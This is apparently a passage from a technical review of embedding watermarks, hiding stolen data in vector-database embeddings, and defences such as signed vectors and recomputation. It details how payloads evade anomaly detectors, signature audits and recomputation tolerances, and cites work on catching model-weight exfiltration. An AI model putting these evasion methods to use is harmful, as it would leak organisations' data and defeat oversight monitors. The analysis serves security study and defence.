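WET does little to hide its watermark. Chen and colleagues found that its vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0 to the originals. Classifiers trained on the watermarked vectors still work, but a customer who already had unmarked vectors from the same model would soon notice that the two sets didn't match. The ownership test also depends on the order of the entries in each vector, and it failed on every dataset when the copier shifted each entry by 100 places.

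### Marks that depend on meaning

Newer schemes mark vectors based on their position in the embedding space. In RegionMarker, the seller reduces the vectors to a few dimensions, divides that smaller space into regions and secretly selects some of the regions. The seller then mixes each vector that falls in a selected region with the embedding of a particular text. Rewording a sentence usually leaves its vector in the same region, so the mark survives.

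The seller can also check for such marks using ordinary texts. Strings of trigger words are easy to recognise, and Li and colleagues trained a classifier to spot them. When the copier's service returned random vectors for those strings, the ownership tests for EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW failed on all four datasets.

But using regions can make an innocent model look like a copy. Texts in the same region are already similar, so they may be closer to the chosen target even without a mark. Chen and colleagues reimplemented RegionMarker because no official code was available. Its ownership test wrongly indicated theft on three of four datasets when they ran it on copies of an unmarked service. Li and colleagues saw the same problem when they put one fixed mark in all their regions. Their scheme, SemMark, instead uses a neural network to compute a mark from each embedding, so similar texts get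 similar marks.

GeoMark keeps a single target but marks only vectors near five chosen points, all far from the target. Chen and colleagues compared GeoMark, their own scheme, with three older ones. The table shows on how many of the four datasets the seller could still prove ownership at a threshold of 0.05. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between marked and original vectors.

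| Scheme | Shared directions removed | Texts reworded by GPT-4o-mini | Entries shifted | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.98 |
| ESpeW | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.97 |
| WET | 4 | 4 | 0 | About 0 |
| GeoMark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |

GeoMark did best, but WARDEN and ESpeW each failed the rewording test on only one dataset. The comparison does not include SemMark or Fei and colleagues' method of varying the text. That method might work differently on GeoMark, since adding an unrelated passage could move a text out of the marked area and remove the mark. A tester might then look for sudden jumps in the vectors instead of vectors that stay close together.

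### Where matters stand

All these tests assume that the copier never sees the same vector with and without its mark. Sharma (2026) drops this assumption in *HaloMark*. Sharma's aim is to prove the source of a stored vector rather than to catch a copied model. The attacker gets marked and clean versions of enough vectors to train a neural network that turns marked vectors back into clean ones. Before the attack, an adapted version of ESpeW distinguished marked vectors from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.71. After the attacker trained on 100,000 pairs, the AUC fell to 0.55, close to guessing.

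HaloMark marks each vector differently, using a fresh random value, and stores the information needed to check the mark in a signed file. Its AUC stayed at 0.997 or higher in the same test. But HaloMark worked with only some of the 11 embedding models that Sharma tried. When a model's vectors vary mainly along a few directions, an attacker can learn those directions and discard everything else, including the mark. With such models, every design failed, even against an attacker with only ten pairs. Sharma found that the marks survived when the number of directions a model effectively uses was above about 19% of the number of entries in each vector, but could not explain why the cutoff lies there.

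Sharma also tested a 4-bit payload, enough to distinguish 16 messages. A vector's spare digits can hold far more, but HaloMark is meant to survive rounding and deliberate attempts to remove it.

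## Data hidden in the vectors of a retrieval database

Someone smuggling data out of a company wants to hide far more in each vector than a watermark holds, and mainly needs to avoid detection. In *VectorSmuggle*, published in May 2026, Wanger tested how well two standard anomaly detectors find hidden data in the database behind a RAG system. On real embeddings, one detector perfectly separated vectors with 512-byte payloads from clean ones, but it did little better than chance with 64-byte payloads.

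### An insider who can write to the database

In Wanger's main scenario, an insider can add vectors to the database and read its backups, but cannot take documents out directly. An email with a payroll file attached would set off the company's data loss prevention software, which scans files and network traffic for sensitive text. The software does not read embeddings, as Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* explains, so the insider hides the payroll data in the vectors of harmless documents. An accomplice then recovers it from a copy of the database.

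An insider with access to backups could also copy the whole database and invert the embeddings. Wanger gives three reasons to hide data in the vectors instead: a bulk copy can set off alarms for large transfers, the insider often wants only a few documents, and a burst of reads leaves clear evidence in the logs.

The size of the vectors weakens the argument about large transfers. A vector of 3,072 numbers takes up 12,288 bytes, and the accomplice has to copy all of them to get a few hundred bytes of hidden data. At 290 bytes per vector, a one-megabyte file requires about 3,450 vectors, or 42 megabytes. That traffic blends in only if the company already routinely sends vectors elsewhere, for example as backups to a hosting provider.

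Wanger is also inconsistent about how much the insider controls. The insider can write to the software that embeds documents and stores the vectors, but when Wanger discusses defences, he treats control of that software as a stronger attack that the study doesn't cover. This matters because an insider who controls the software may also control any check that runs inside it.

Someone who can only send queries gets far less out of the database. A search that returns ten documents in order from a collection of a million conveys at most about 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Wanger did not test this case.

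### Kinds of alteration

Wanger tested four basic changes to vectors. Noise adds a different small number to each entry, and an offset adds the same fixed numbers to every vector in a batch. Rotation turns a vector without changing its length, and scaling changes only the length. Combining the changes did not hide them better, because the vector could still be detected by its most visible change.

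Another method splits a document across several embedding models and keeps the pieces in separate databases. Each stored vector is exactly what its model produced, so there is no anomaly for a detector to find. A monitor would instead have to detect that a collection contains vectors from the wrong model. Wanger did not run the anomaly detectors on this method.

### Detection with 27 training vectors

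Wanger embedded 68 chunks of invented employee records, payroll data, financial reports and software documentation with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. He fitted two detectors to 27 of the vectors:

- An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random entries. If a few splits are enough to separate a vector from the rest, the vector is suspicious.
- A One-Class SVM draws a boundary around the region where the training vectors lie. A vector becomes more suspicious the further outside it falls.

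He then altered the remaining 41 vectors and compared their scores with the scores of the same 41 vectors before the change.

| Alteration | Cosine similarity to original | Isolation Forest AUC | One-Class SVM AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.501 |
| Scaling by 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.404 | 0.289 |
| Noise of 0.005 | 0.964 | 0.638 | 0.796 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.874 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
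| Noise of 0.05 | 0.336 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Offset of 0.05 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Noise of 0.005 is small for a single entry, but across all 3,072 entries it moves the original vector, which has a length of 1, by about 0.005 × √3,072 ≈ 0.28.

By the same arithmetic, the noise lengthens the vector to about √(1 + 0.28²) ≈ 1.04. Measuring lengths would be a simpler check, and it should expose even the weakest noise, as well as the scaling that both detectors missed. Wanger reports no such test. Many systems scale vectors back to length 1, which would remove the change in length and might also make the detectors less accurate.

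An AUC below 0.5, as for scaling, means that the detectors scored the altered vectors as more normal than the clean ones. Yet Wanger's conclusion lists scaling among the changes that a standard detector caught at every setting, and Help Net Security repeats the claim that detectors catch it reliably. The detectors did better than chance on the weakest noise, but an AUC of 0.796 is also far from reliable detection.

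Forty-one clean vectors are too few to measure a low false-positive rate, because one false alarm is already 2.4%. Wanger's detection rates "at 1%" are therefore rates with no false alarms among the 41, and the true false-positive rate could still be several percent. With no false alarms, the Isolation Forest caught 4 of the 41 vectors with noise of 0.005 and 16 of those with noise of 0.01.

### Why small rotations escape notice

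Wanger repeated the test with four open embedding models. Small rotations scored about 0.50 on all four, and he concludes that these detectors cannot pick up rotation, whichever model is used. He argues this is because rotation preserves the lengths of vectors, the similarities between vectors that undergo the same rotation, and the statistics of each entry.

Rotation does not generally preserve the statistics of each entry. For example, a quarter turn changes (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it would move a batch of vectors close to (1, 0) to somewhere close to (0, 1). A detector fitted to the clean batch would immediately flag the rotated vectors.

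A simpler explanation is that the rotation barely changed the vectors, whose cosine similarity to the originals rounds to 1.000. The results for nomic-embed-text, one of the four open models, support this. On the other three, the One-Class SVM detected noise with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 and offsets with an AUC of 1.000. On nomic-embed-text, it scored 0.500 for noise and 0.522 for offsets, about the same as for rotation. Noise and offsets also barely changed this model's vectors, which kept a similarity of at least 0.999 to the originals. This model's vectors were probably much longer than 1, so adding the same numbers changed them proportionally less.

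Wanger also repeated the small-rotation test with nomic-embed-text on 16,763 chunks of medical text and 10,002 chunks of questions from Quora. The AUC for rotation was 0.500 on both collections, and the AUCs for noise and offsets were again close to 0.5. The larger test confirms that the detectors miss changes that hardly move a vector, but it gives no evidence that rotation is harder to detect than noise or offsets.

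Larger rotations did escape detection in one experiment. Wanger tried 35 settings on random vectors of 384 numbers, and neither detector scored above about 0.53, even when the similarity to the originals fell to 0.68. But he drew those vectors from a distribution that looks the same in every direction, so rotating them leaves the distribution unchanged. Cachin's divergence between the clean and altered vectors is then zero, and no detector could do better than guess. Real embeddings cluster in certain directions, and a large rotation can move a vector out of the cluster.

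### How many bytes a rotation can carry

To measure capacity, Wanger built a working version of the rotation method in which every two entries of a vector can carry ten bits. For 3,072 entries, the most it can hold is

(3,072 / 2) × 10 bits = 15,360 bits = 1,920 bytes,

or roughly 300 words of plain English. Help Net Security reports this figure right after the finding that detectors miss rotation, but the two results come from different experiments. A vector with 1,920 hidden bytes has a cosine similarity of about 0 to the original, so a search can no longer find the document. On real embeddings, both detectors also recognise such vectors almost perfectly. Wanger did not measure how much the small, undetected rotations can carry.

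A shorter payload changes fewer pairs of entries. If it changes *K* pairs in a vector with *d* entries, the average similarity to the original is

cos ≈ 1 − 2*K*/*d*

Wanger takes a similarity of 0.7 as a rough lower limit for useful search, which limits *K* to 0.15 · *d*. He puts this at about 230 pairs, or 290 bytes. But 0.15 × 3,072 is 461 pairs, which hold about 576 bytes at ten bits each. His measurements agree with the higher figure, since vectors with 512-byte payloads still had a similarity of about 0.7. A payload of 290 bytes corresponds to a similarity of about 0.85.

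Wanger then ran the detectors on vectors with payloads of different sizes, using the same 27 training and 41 test vectors as before. The ranges in the table cover three number formats, with 64, 32 and 16 bits per entry.

| Payload per vector | Cosine similarity to original | Isolation Forest AUC | One-Class SVM AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.97–0.98 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.58–0.61 |
| 256 bytes | 0.84–0.87 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.86–0.92 |
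| 512 bytes | 0.70–0.72 | 0.72–0.79 | 1.00 |
| 1,920 bytes | About 0 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |

How much protection this gives depends on what the insider wants to take. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, so a single vector with a 64-byte payload could hold two such keys, and neither detector would be likely to flag it. A one-megabyte file would need nearly 2,000 vectors at 512 bytes each, all clearly abnormal, or more than 15,000 vectors at 64 bytes each.

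Even an AUC of 0.90 may be too low for a large database. If the scores of clean and altered vectors follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches about 30% of altered vectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 10% at a rate of 0.1%. Wanger reports only the AUC for these payloads, so the actual detection rates are unknown.

A monitor could detect altered vectors more reliably by judging them in groups. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 0.60 means that altered vectors score on average 0.36 standard deviations above clean ones. That difference is too small to identify a single altered vector, but the average over 100 altered vectors from one uploader would be about 3.6 standard errors above normal. The monitor would have to compare them with vectors from similar documents, because an uploader who writes about an unusual subject will also get unusual scores. Wanger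 did not test vectors in groups. With only 41 vectors, an AUC of 0.60 is also hard to distinguish from 0.50.

Both detectors also failed against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked, but Wanger did not check whether the vectors that evaded them could also carry a payload.

### What the receiver needs

The receiver in Wanger's capacity test already has the unaltered vector. He justifies this by assuming that the insider and the accomplice wrote the documents themselves. His capacity figures therefore apply to planted documents. To use the vectors of existing company files, the accomplice would also need copies of the originals, which would be many times larger than the payload.

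An insider who plants documents may not care whether search can still find them, since no employee is looking for them. The lower limit of 0.7 on the similarity then no longer restricts the payload, and only the risk of detection would stop the insider from filling the vectors to the 1,920-byte maximum.

The assumption also helps a monitor with the same embedding model, who can compute the clean vector from the stored text just as the accomplice can.

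For each payload size, Wanger applied the same rotation to every vector in a batch and decoded only the first. He recovered the payload without bit errors at every size and in all three number formats, so the method works. But every vector in a batch carried the same payload, whereas a real transfer would need a different rotation for each vector. The AUC for each payload size and format also comes from one randomly chosen rotation, and another might be easier or harder to detect.

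### Did more training data help?

Twenty-seven vectors are very few to train a detector on, and a company could use millions. Wanger therefore repeated the capacity test on the 16,763 medical chunks, this time training the detector on 6,705 vectors. The One-Class SVM's AUC for 64-byte payloads rose from about 0.6 to between 0.83 and 0.92. He concludes that a larger training set improves the detector.

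The new test also used a different embedding model, nomic-embed-text, whose vectors have 768 entries, compared with 3,072 for OpenAI's. A 64-byte payload changes 52 pairs of entries, which is 3% of the pairs in the longer vector but 14% in the shorter one, so the same payload does far more damage to the shorter vector. A fairer comparison would use payloads that change the same share of each vector.

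| Share of pairs changed | 3,072 entries, 27 training vectors | 768 entries, 6,705 training vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14% | 256 bytes: AUC 0.86–0.92 | 64 bytes: AUC 0.83–0.92 |
| 27% | 512 bytes: AUC 1.00 | 128 bytes: AUC 0.99–1.00 |

On this comparison, the One-Class SVM did about equally well in both tests. Training on 250 times as much data brought no visible benefit, although differences between the models or the texts could have masked one. Checking this would require a test that varies only the number of training vectors and keeps the model and the collection fixed.

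The result suggests that longer embeddings can hide more data. At about the same AUC, a vector with four times as many entries carried four times as many bytes.

### Effect on search results

An operator might notice altered vectors because search gets worse. To test this, Wanger had a language model write three paraphrased queries for each of the 68 chunks (204 in all). He altered the stored vectors but not the queries, and counted how often the right chunk ranked first.

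| Alteration | Right chunk first | Right chunk in top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| Small rotation | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| Scaling | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 80.4% | 99.5% |
| Offset | 74.5% | 96.1% |

With noise of 0.01, five fewer of the 204 queries returned the correct result first, a drop that an operator could easily attribute to ordinary variation. The One-Class SVM perfectly separated vectors with the same noise from clean ones, so monitoring search quality is a much less sensitive check than running a detector.

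Wanger did not run this test on vectors with large rotation payloads, so no search results support his limit of 0.7. The formula for average similarity gives a rough estimate of the effect. A payload that lowers a vector's similarity to its original to 0.7 also lowers its similarity to any query by about 30% on average, so a document that scored 0.60 would score about 0.42.

If the insider altered every vector in the database, all similarity scores would fall by roughly the same share and the ranking might largely hold, but if only some were altered, unaltered documents would overtake them. The average gap between the first and second results on the clean database was only 0.087. Search is also easier in this 68-chunk collection than in a real database, which has many more near matches.

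### Does compression remove the payload?

Wanger concludes that hidden data survives the 8-bit rounding that many databases offer. He rounded the altered vectors and found that their cosine similarity to the originals stayed the same to three decimal places.

That measurement cannot show whether a payload survives, because rounding can erase the digits that carry it and still leave the similarity almost exactly 1. To test this, Wanger would have had to decode a payload after the 8-bit rounding, as he did for 16-bit numbers.

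A rough calculation suggests that a full payload would not survive 8-bit rounding intact. Storing ten bits in each pair of entries requires 1,024 distinct positions, which are typically about 0.0002 apart in a vector of length 1 with 3,072 entries. If the entries range from −0.05 to 0.05, one 8-bit step is about 0.0004 wide, so rounding would often turn one position into another.

In a second experiment, Wanger stored 500 random vectors of 128 numbers in seven storage configurations and read them back. Four configurations used the search library FAISS, and three used vector databases (one Chroma and two Qdrant). Five of the seven returned the vectors unchanged, including Qdrant with 8-bit compression. According to Qdrant's *Vector Quantization Methods*, Qdrant searches the compressed vectors but also keeps the originals. Anyone who reads the originals gets the whole payload, no matter how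 much the search copy is compressed.

The two exceptions were FAISS configurations with product quantization, which cuts a vector into sections and replaces each with the number of the closest match among 256 stored patterns. Even clean vectors had a similarity to the originals of only 0.76 with eight sections and 0.88 with sixteen. Wanger estimates from these figures that the payload shrinks by 12% to 24%.

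The true loss must be far greater. Each pattern number takes 8 bits, so eight sections hold 64 bits, plus a short number for the vector's group. Wanger's rotation method can put 640 bits into a vector of 128 entries. At least about nine tenths of a full payload must therefore be lost, or about four fifths with sixteen sections, and the remaining bits also have to describe the document. If no copy of the original vectors is kept, product quantization is a much stronger barrier than it would appear from Wanger's figures, though it also makes search less accurate.

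Operators should not assume that compression is on. Wanger calls 8-bit compression Qdrant's default, but Qdrant's *Quantization* and *Cut Your Memory Footprint at Scale* both present it as optional. Weaviate, another vector database, applies no compression unless the operator configures it.

A newer storage format might remove payloads more reliably. In version 1.19, Qdrant added an option that stores 4 bits per entry and keeps no full-precision copy, so a vector of 3,072 entries takes up about 1,536 bytes, less than the 1,920-byte payload alone. Wanger's experiments do not cover this format, so it is unknown how much of a smaller payload would survive.

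### What the databases check

Wanger found no built-in defence against altered vectors in the major vector databases. The databases encrypt connections and stored data, restrict who can use them and log access. None of them checks whether a vector has changed since the model produced it, flags unusual vectors on arrival or attaches a signature to them. Wanger attributes this to companies first using these databases for recommendations and public search, where the vectors were not confidential. Both detectors can score a batch in under a second, so computing time is not the obstacle.

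Access logs may be more useful than Wanger's emphasis on the vectors suggests. Besides watching who reads raw vectors, a monitor could look for uploaders whose documents nobody ever retrieves. Neither check depends on how the insider altered the vectors. Backups would need separate monitoring, because copying a backup file may leave no trace in the database's logs.

Wanger has a stake in how readers judge statistical detection because he works for ThirdKey, which publishes VectorPin, the signature scheme that the study recommends as the more durable defence. He writes that VectorPin's open-source release is partly meant to make it easier for a database vendor to adopt or acquire it. However, the software is free, the code for the experiments is public, and the study includes the results on real embeddings that weaken its claim about rotation.

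As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or detailed critique. The evidence on how well detectors find rotation payloads in real embeddings still comes from two datasets, a set of 68 invented chunks and one medical collection, which were embedded with different models.

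## Checking stored vectors by signature or recomputation

An anomaly detector can only tell whether a vector looks unusual, but a monitor can also check whether it is the right vector for its text. If a trusted service signs each vector it creates, anyone can later confirm that the numbers have not changed since. A monitor that has the source text and the embedding model can instead recompute the vector and compare it with the stored one. A signature exposes even a change in the last digit, but only if the change was made after signing. Recomputation also exposes earlier changes, but the monitor usually has to tolerate small differences between runs, and someone can hide data within that tolerance.

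### How VectorPin works

VectorPin, the signature scheme that Wanger proposes, gives every vector a short signed record called a pin:

1. The embedding service hashes the source text with SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing the text changes the number, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same one.
2. The service writes the vector as bytes in a fixed order, with 32 or 64 bits per entry, and hashes those bytes.
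3. It puts both hashes in the pin, along with the name of the embedding model, the number format, the number of entries and the time. It can also add a hash of the model and other labels.
4. It signs the pin with a private key, using the Ed25519 signature scheme, and stores the pin next to the vector.
5. Whoever reads the vector later checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the stored text and vector again, and compares the hashes with those in the pin.

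Suppose an insider changes one entry of a signed vector from 0.6 to 0.6004. The vector's hash no longer matches the one in the pin. Replacing the hash in the pin would invalidate the signature, and the insider can't sign a new pin without the private key. The size and pattern of the change make no difference, so VectorPin also catches the small rotations that anomaly detectors miss.

The verifier reports an altered vector, a different text and an unexpected model as separate results. A text mismatch may only mean that someone edited a document without re-embedding it, whereas an altered vector is more suspicious. Wanger recommends removing a failed record from search until the organisation re-embeds its source text.

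ThirdKey's *VectorPin* project page reports that a full check of a 3,072-number vector on a laptop takes 42 microseconds in Rust and 79 in Python. Checking a million vectors would therefore take about 42 or 79 seconds, plus the time needed to read them from the database.

### Ways to misuse the signatures

Software can save time by checking the signature without hashing the vector. This confirms only that a trusted key signed the pin, so an altered vector that still has its original pin will pass. Wanger suggests this quick check as an option during retrieval, with full checks in nightly or hourly audits. An insider who can write to the database could then alter vectors after one audit, copy them and restore the originals before the next. If an accomplice reads the payload from a backup, as in Wanger's main scenario, the operator has to audit the backups too.

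ThirdKey's audit commands signal an error when a verification fails, but they count records without pins separately from failed ones. An insider might avoid the error by deleting the pin of an altered vector. Once an organisation has signed its whole collection, it should treat every missing pin as a failure.

Signature checks can also raise false alarms, because the hashes match only if every bit is the same. If the database scales vectors to length 1 after signing, or returns rounded copies, vectors would fail the check even if nobody had tampered with them. To avoid this, the service has to sign the vectors in the form the database will return.

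### What a valid pin can miss

The table assumes that the verifier does the full check and has the stored text.

| What someone does | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| Alters the vector after signing | Yes |
| Replaces the text after signing | Yes |
| Signs an altered vector with an untrusted key | Yes |
| Signs an altered vector with a stolen trusted key | No |
| Alters the vector before the service signs it | No |
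| Alters the text before the service embeds it | No |
| Copies a text with its vector and pin to another record | Only if the pin names the original record and the verifier checks this |

An insider could leak salary data by copying a whole record, unchanged, from a restricted collection to one that all employees can search, and the hashes and signature would still be valid. The first version of VectorPin lets operators prevent this by adding the record, collection and customer identifiers to the signed labels. ThirdKey has since released a second version, whose pins are incompatible with those of the first. According to Docs.rs' *Module verifier*, the new verifier accepts identifiers for the same purpose and can limit the period during which a key is valid, but both features are optional.

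VectorPin can miss an attack that splits a document across several embedding models, although Wanger also lists this among the attacks that it detects, as a model mismatch. Each pin can correctly name its model, and all the checks pass if the verifier for each database expects the model that the insider used there.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a text is true. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* ("Security issues of vector databases and embeddings"), tested a small collection containing an approved refund policy of 30 days and an unapproved one of 180 days, worded to resemble the question. Search ranked the unapproved policy first, with a similarity of 0.783 compared with 0.716 for the approved one. The unapproved policy's vector was a genuine embedding of its text, so neither a signature check nor recomputation would have flagged it.

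### Who controls the signing

VectorPin protects a vector only after it is signed, and signing happens inside the ingestion pipeline, to which Wanger's insider can write. ThirdKey lists a "poisoned ingestion pipeline" among the threats that VectorPin addresses, but excludes an attacker who gets a malicious vector signed with a legitimate key during ingestion. VectorPin therefore exposes the insider's change only if they make it after signing, because a vector altered between the embedding model and the signature gets a valid pin.

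Wanger recommends that the embedding service sign each vector as soon as the model produces it, with a key that only this service can use. But the service also has to compute the vector itself from the submitted text. If it signs any vector that a caller sends, the insider can alter a vector and then request a signature, without stealing the key.

VectorPin's signing function doesn't check that a vector was computed from its text, because it takes the two as separate inputs and never runs the embedding model. ThirdKey's sample code for protecting an existing database signs the vectors already stored there. If an insider has altered some of them, the altered vectors receive valid pins. An organisation with an existing database should therefore recompute the embeddings before signing anything.

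The insider must also be unable to change the embedding service's code. Wanger describes this person as a privileged engineer, perhaps someone who keeps the production system running, and in many companies such an engineer could install a modified service. To prevent this, another team would have to run the service or at least approve every change to it. Wanger suggests adding in-toto, which records each step of a pipeline in signed statements, but this helps only if the insider cannot produce those statements.

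A service that the insider could not tamper with would prevent them from hiding information in the vector's digits. The insider could still choose which documents to submit, and could hide information in the documents' wording.

### Recomputing the embedding

To recompute an embedding, a monitor needs the same version of the model and the exact text that the service embedded, including any instruction that the software added to the chunk. The name of a commercial model may not identify the version, since the provider could update the model without renaming it. With an open model, the monitor can compare the model files with the hash in the pin, if there is one. If the organisation has deleted the text or the provider has withdrawn the model, the monitor can no longer recompute the embedding.

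Recomputation is much more sensitive than anomaly detection because the monitor compares each vector with its own correct value instead of with a range of normal vectors. The 64-byte payloads that Wanger's anomaly detectors largely missed moved OpenAI's vectors, which have length 1, by about 0.22. If all 3,072 entries differed by a millionth between runs, the vector would move by only about 0.00006, roughly 1/4,000 as far.

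The monitor should compare the vectors entry by entry, because small changes to the entries barely affect cosine similarity. Eric calculated similarities in two ways, directly and with Qdrant, and accepted differences of up to 0.00001 between the scores. The actual differences were at most 0.00000007. Both calculations used the same vectors, so these figures don't measure how much an embedding model varies between runs. If a monitor applied the same tolerance to the similarity between a stored vector and its recomputed version, every entry of a 1,536-number vector could be off by about 0.0001 and the vector would still pass.

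Running the model on every chunk costs far more than checking signatures, but a random sample can reveal large transfers. Suppose an insider has spread a file over 2,000 vectors in a database of a million. If the monitor recomputes 5,000 chosen at random, the chance of missing all 2,000 is about

(1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

If an encryption key is hidden in a single vector, the same sample has only a 0.5% chance of including that vector. An organisation worried about small secrets would have to recompute every vector, or at least those uploaded by people with sensitive access.

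### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 both times and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many texts they process together.

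These differences disappear if the conditions are the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites 2025 work by He and Thinking Machines Lab and by Cankaya, which found that many fast inference systems already give bit-for-bit identical results with the same hardware, low-level programs and batch size. An organisation that runs its own embedding model could record these conditions and repeat them during an audit, and would then need no tolerance when comparing vectors. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control the provider's hardware or batches, so they have to allow for some variation.

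Most recent research on checking models by recomputation concerns text generation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides the language model's parameters in its answers. A trusted server repeats the computation with the same random seed and estimates how likely each token is, given the variation between honest runs. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hiding data. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is unclear, because it is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.

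*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still get past such a check. For a cluster of 200,000 processors, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is much shorter than 200 days mostly because the cluster would produce more text, about 35 trillion tokens a day. Small leaks per vector would add up in the same way in a database with billions of vectors.

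*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) used a similar method to detect when a provider had secretly compressed a model to 4 bits per parameter. The method reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, despite ordinary variation between runs. A second version compares compressed copies of the model's internal vectors, and Rinberg and colleagues report that it is as accurate with only two tokens.

Embeddings are easier to check than generated text in one respect, because computing them involves no random sampling. But tiny numerical differences between runs change the digits of a stored embedding, whereas they rarely change which token a language model outputs. The leak rates for text therefore can't simply be applied to embeddings. An operator would have to set the tolerance by embedding the same texts repeatedly, on different hardware and in batches of different sizes.

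### How much data fits within the tolerance

The following example is illustrative. Take a vector of length 1 with 1,536 entries, all close to 0.0255 (which is 1/√1,536). In 32-bit format, neighbouring values of that size are 2⁻²⁹ apart, or about 0.0000000019. If the monitor accepts any entry within a millionth of the recomputed value, the accepted range is 0.000002 wide and contains

0.000002 / 2⁻²⁹ ≈ 1,074 values.

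Choosing one of 1,074 values conveys about 10 bits, so the whole vector could carry 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes. This equals the maximum for Wanger's rotation method only by coincidence. The payload would move the vector by at most 0.00004, too little to affect search noticeably or to give an anomaly detector much signal.

The real capacity would be somewhat lower, because the insider can't predict exactly what the monitor will compute and so has to keep away from the edges of the range. A monitor could also check how the differences are distributed. Most differences between honest runs are probably much smaller than the largest one the monitor has to tolerate, while a full payload would spread the differences evenly across the range.

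Rounding the stored numbers removes most of this space. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, neighbouring values near 0.0255 are 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015, apart. For most entries, every number within a millionth of the recomputed value rounds to the same 16-bit value, so the monitor can require that value. An entry can legitimately round either way only if its recomputed value is within a millionth of the midpoint between two 16-bit values. About 13% of entries (0.000002 / 0.000015), or around 200 of the 1,536, are this close. Each can carry one bit, which leaves about 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

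The monitor must accept a neighbouring value only for those 200 or so entries. If it accepted the two nearest values for every entry, 1,536 hidden bits could pass. The table shows how the number format and the tolerance affect the result.

| Stored format | Gap between values | Bits per vector, tolerance 0.000001 | Bits per vector, tolerance 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0000000019 | About 15,400 | About 20,600 |
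| 16-bit | 0.000015 | About 200 | About 1,800 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, fewer digits) | 0.00012 | About 25 | About 250 |
| 8-bit, from −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.0008 | About 4 | About 40 |

At 25 bytes per vector, hiding a 32-byte encryption key takes two vectors and hiding a one-megabyte file takes 40,000. Rounding works only if the database deletes the full-precision copy, and without recomputation an insider could still put a payload in the digits that remain. For text generation, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests the related defence of adding just enough noise to cover up the variation between runs.

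A monitor that has recomputed a vector can replace the stored vector with its own result. This removes the whole payload, whatever the tolerance, and a trusted service can then sign the new vector. If the old vector was outside the tolerance, the monitor should keep a copy as evidence. Replacing and signing the vectors seems the most thorough option for an organisation that still has its texts and controls the embedding model, although it does not affect copies that someone has already taken.

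### What OWASP and FINOS recommend

On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released a new list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Vector and embedding weaknesses moved from eighth to ninth place, and the security company Invicti says the category's scope is unchanged. According to Eric, the entry covers leaks between customers who share a database, embedding inversion, poisoning, interference with search, attempts to learn whether a database contains a given text, and poisoned caches. It advises operators to have the server limit each search to records the user may read before ranking them, instead of removing forbidden results afterwards.

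The 2025 version, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, warned about harmful content, manipulated outputs and access to sensitive information. According to Security Boulevard (2025), OWASP mainly recommends access controls, separate datasets, validation of incoming data and regular audits of sources. These measures may stop an outsider from reaching the database or planting a false document, but an authorised insider can comply with all of them and still alter a vector's digits.

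FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, addresses alterations more directly in *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, part of its AI governance framework. FINOS acknowledges that malicious changes to embeddings are hard to spot. It calls for access management, encryption and auditing, but not for signatures or recomputation. Good audit logs could show who wrote a vector and when, which would help investigators once another check had found a problem.

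### Integrity checks on the market

The major vector databases that Wanger surveyed have no built-in integrity check, so operators have to add one. ThirdKey offers VectorPin add-ons for LanceDB, Chroma, Pinecone and Qdrant. As of version 0.1.1, from May 2026, ThirdKey still described all four add-ons as alpha software and had no hosted signing service.

At least one smaller product, SolVec, has a built-in check. SolVec's *Verification Guide* describes a function that combines hashes in pairs until a single 32-byte value remains. SolVec stores that value on the Solana blockchain, and users can recompute it later to see whether the collection has changed. The guide refers both to hashing an ID and to "vector hashes", so it's unclear whether the check covers the numbers in each vector. A customer can test this by altering one number in a test collection and seeing whether the check fails. Like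 VectorPin, SolVec can't show that a vector was correct when it was first stored.

ordvec, an open-source tool, compares a vector index file with a list of SHA-256 hashes. It doesn't sign the list, so an insider who can replace both the file and the list can make them match.

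## Models trained to leak secrets in ordinary text

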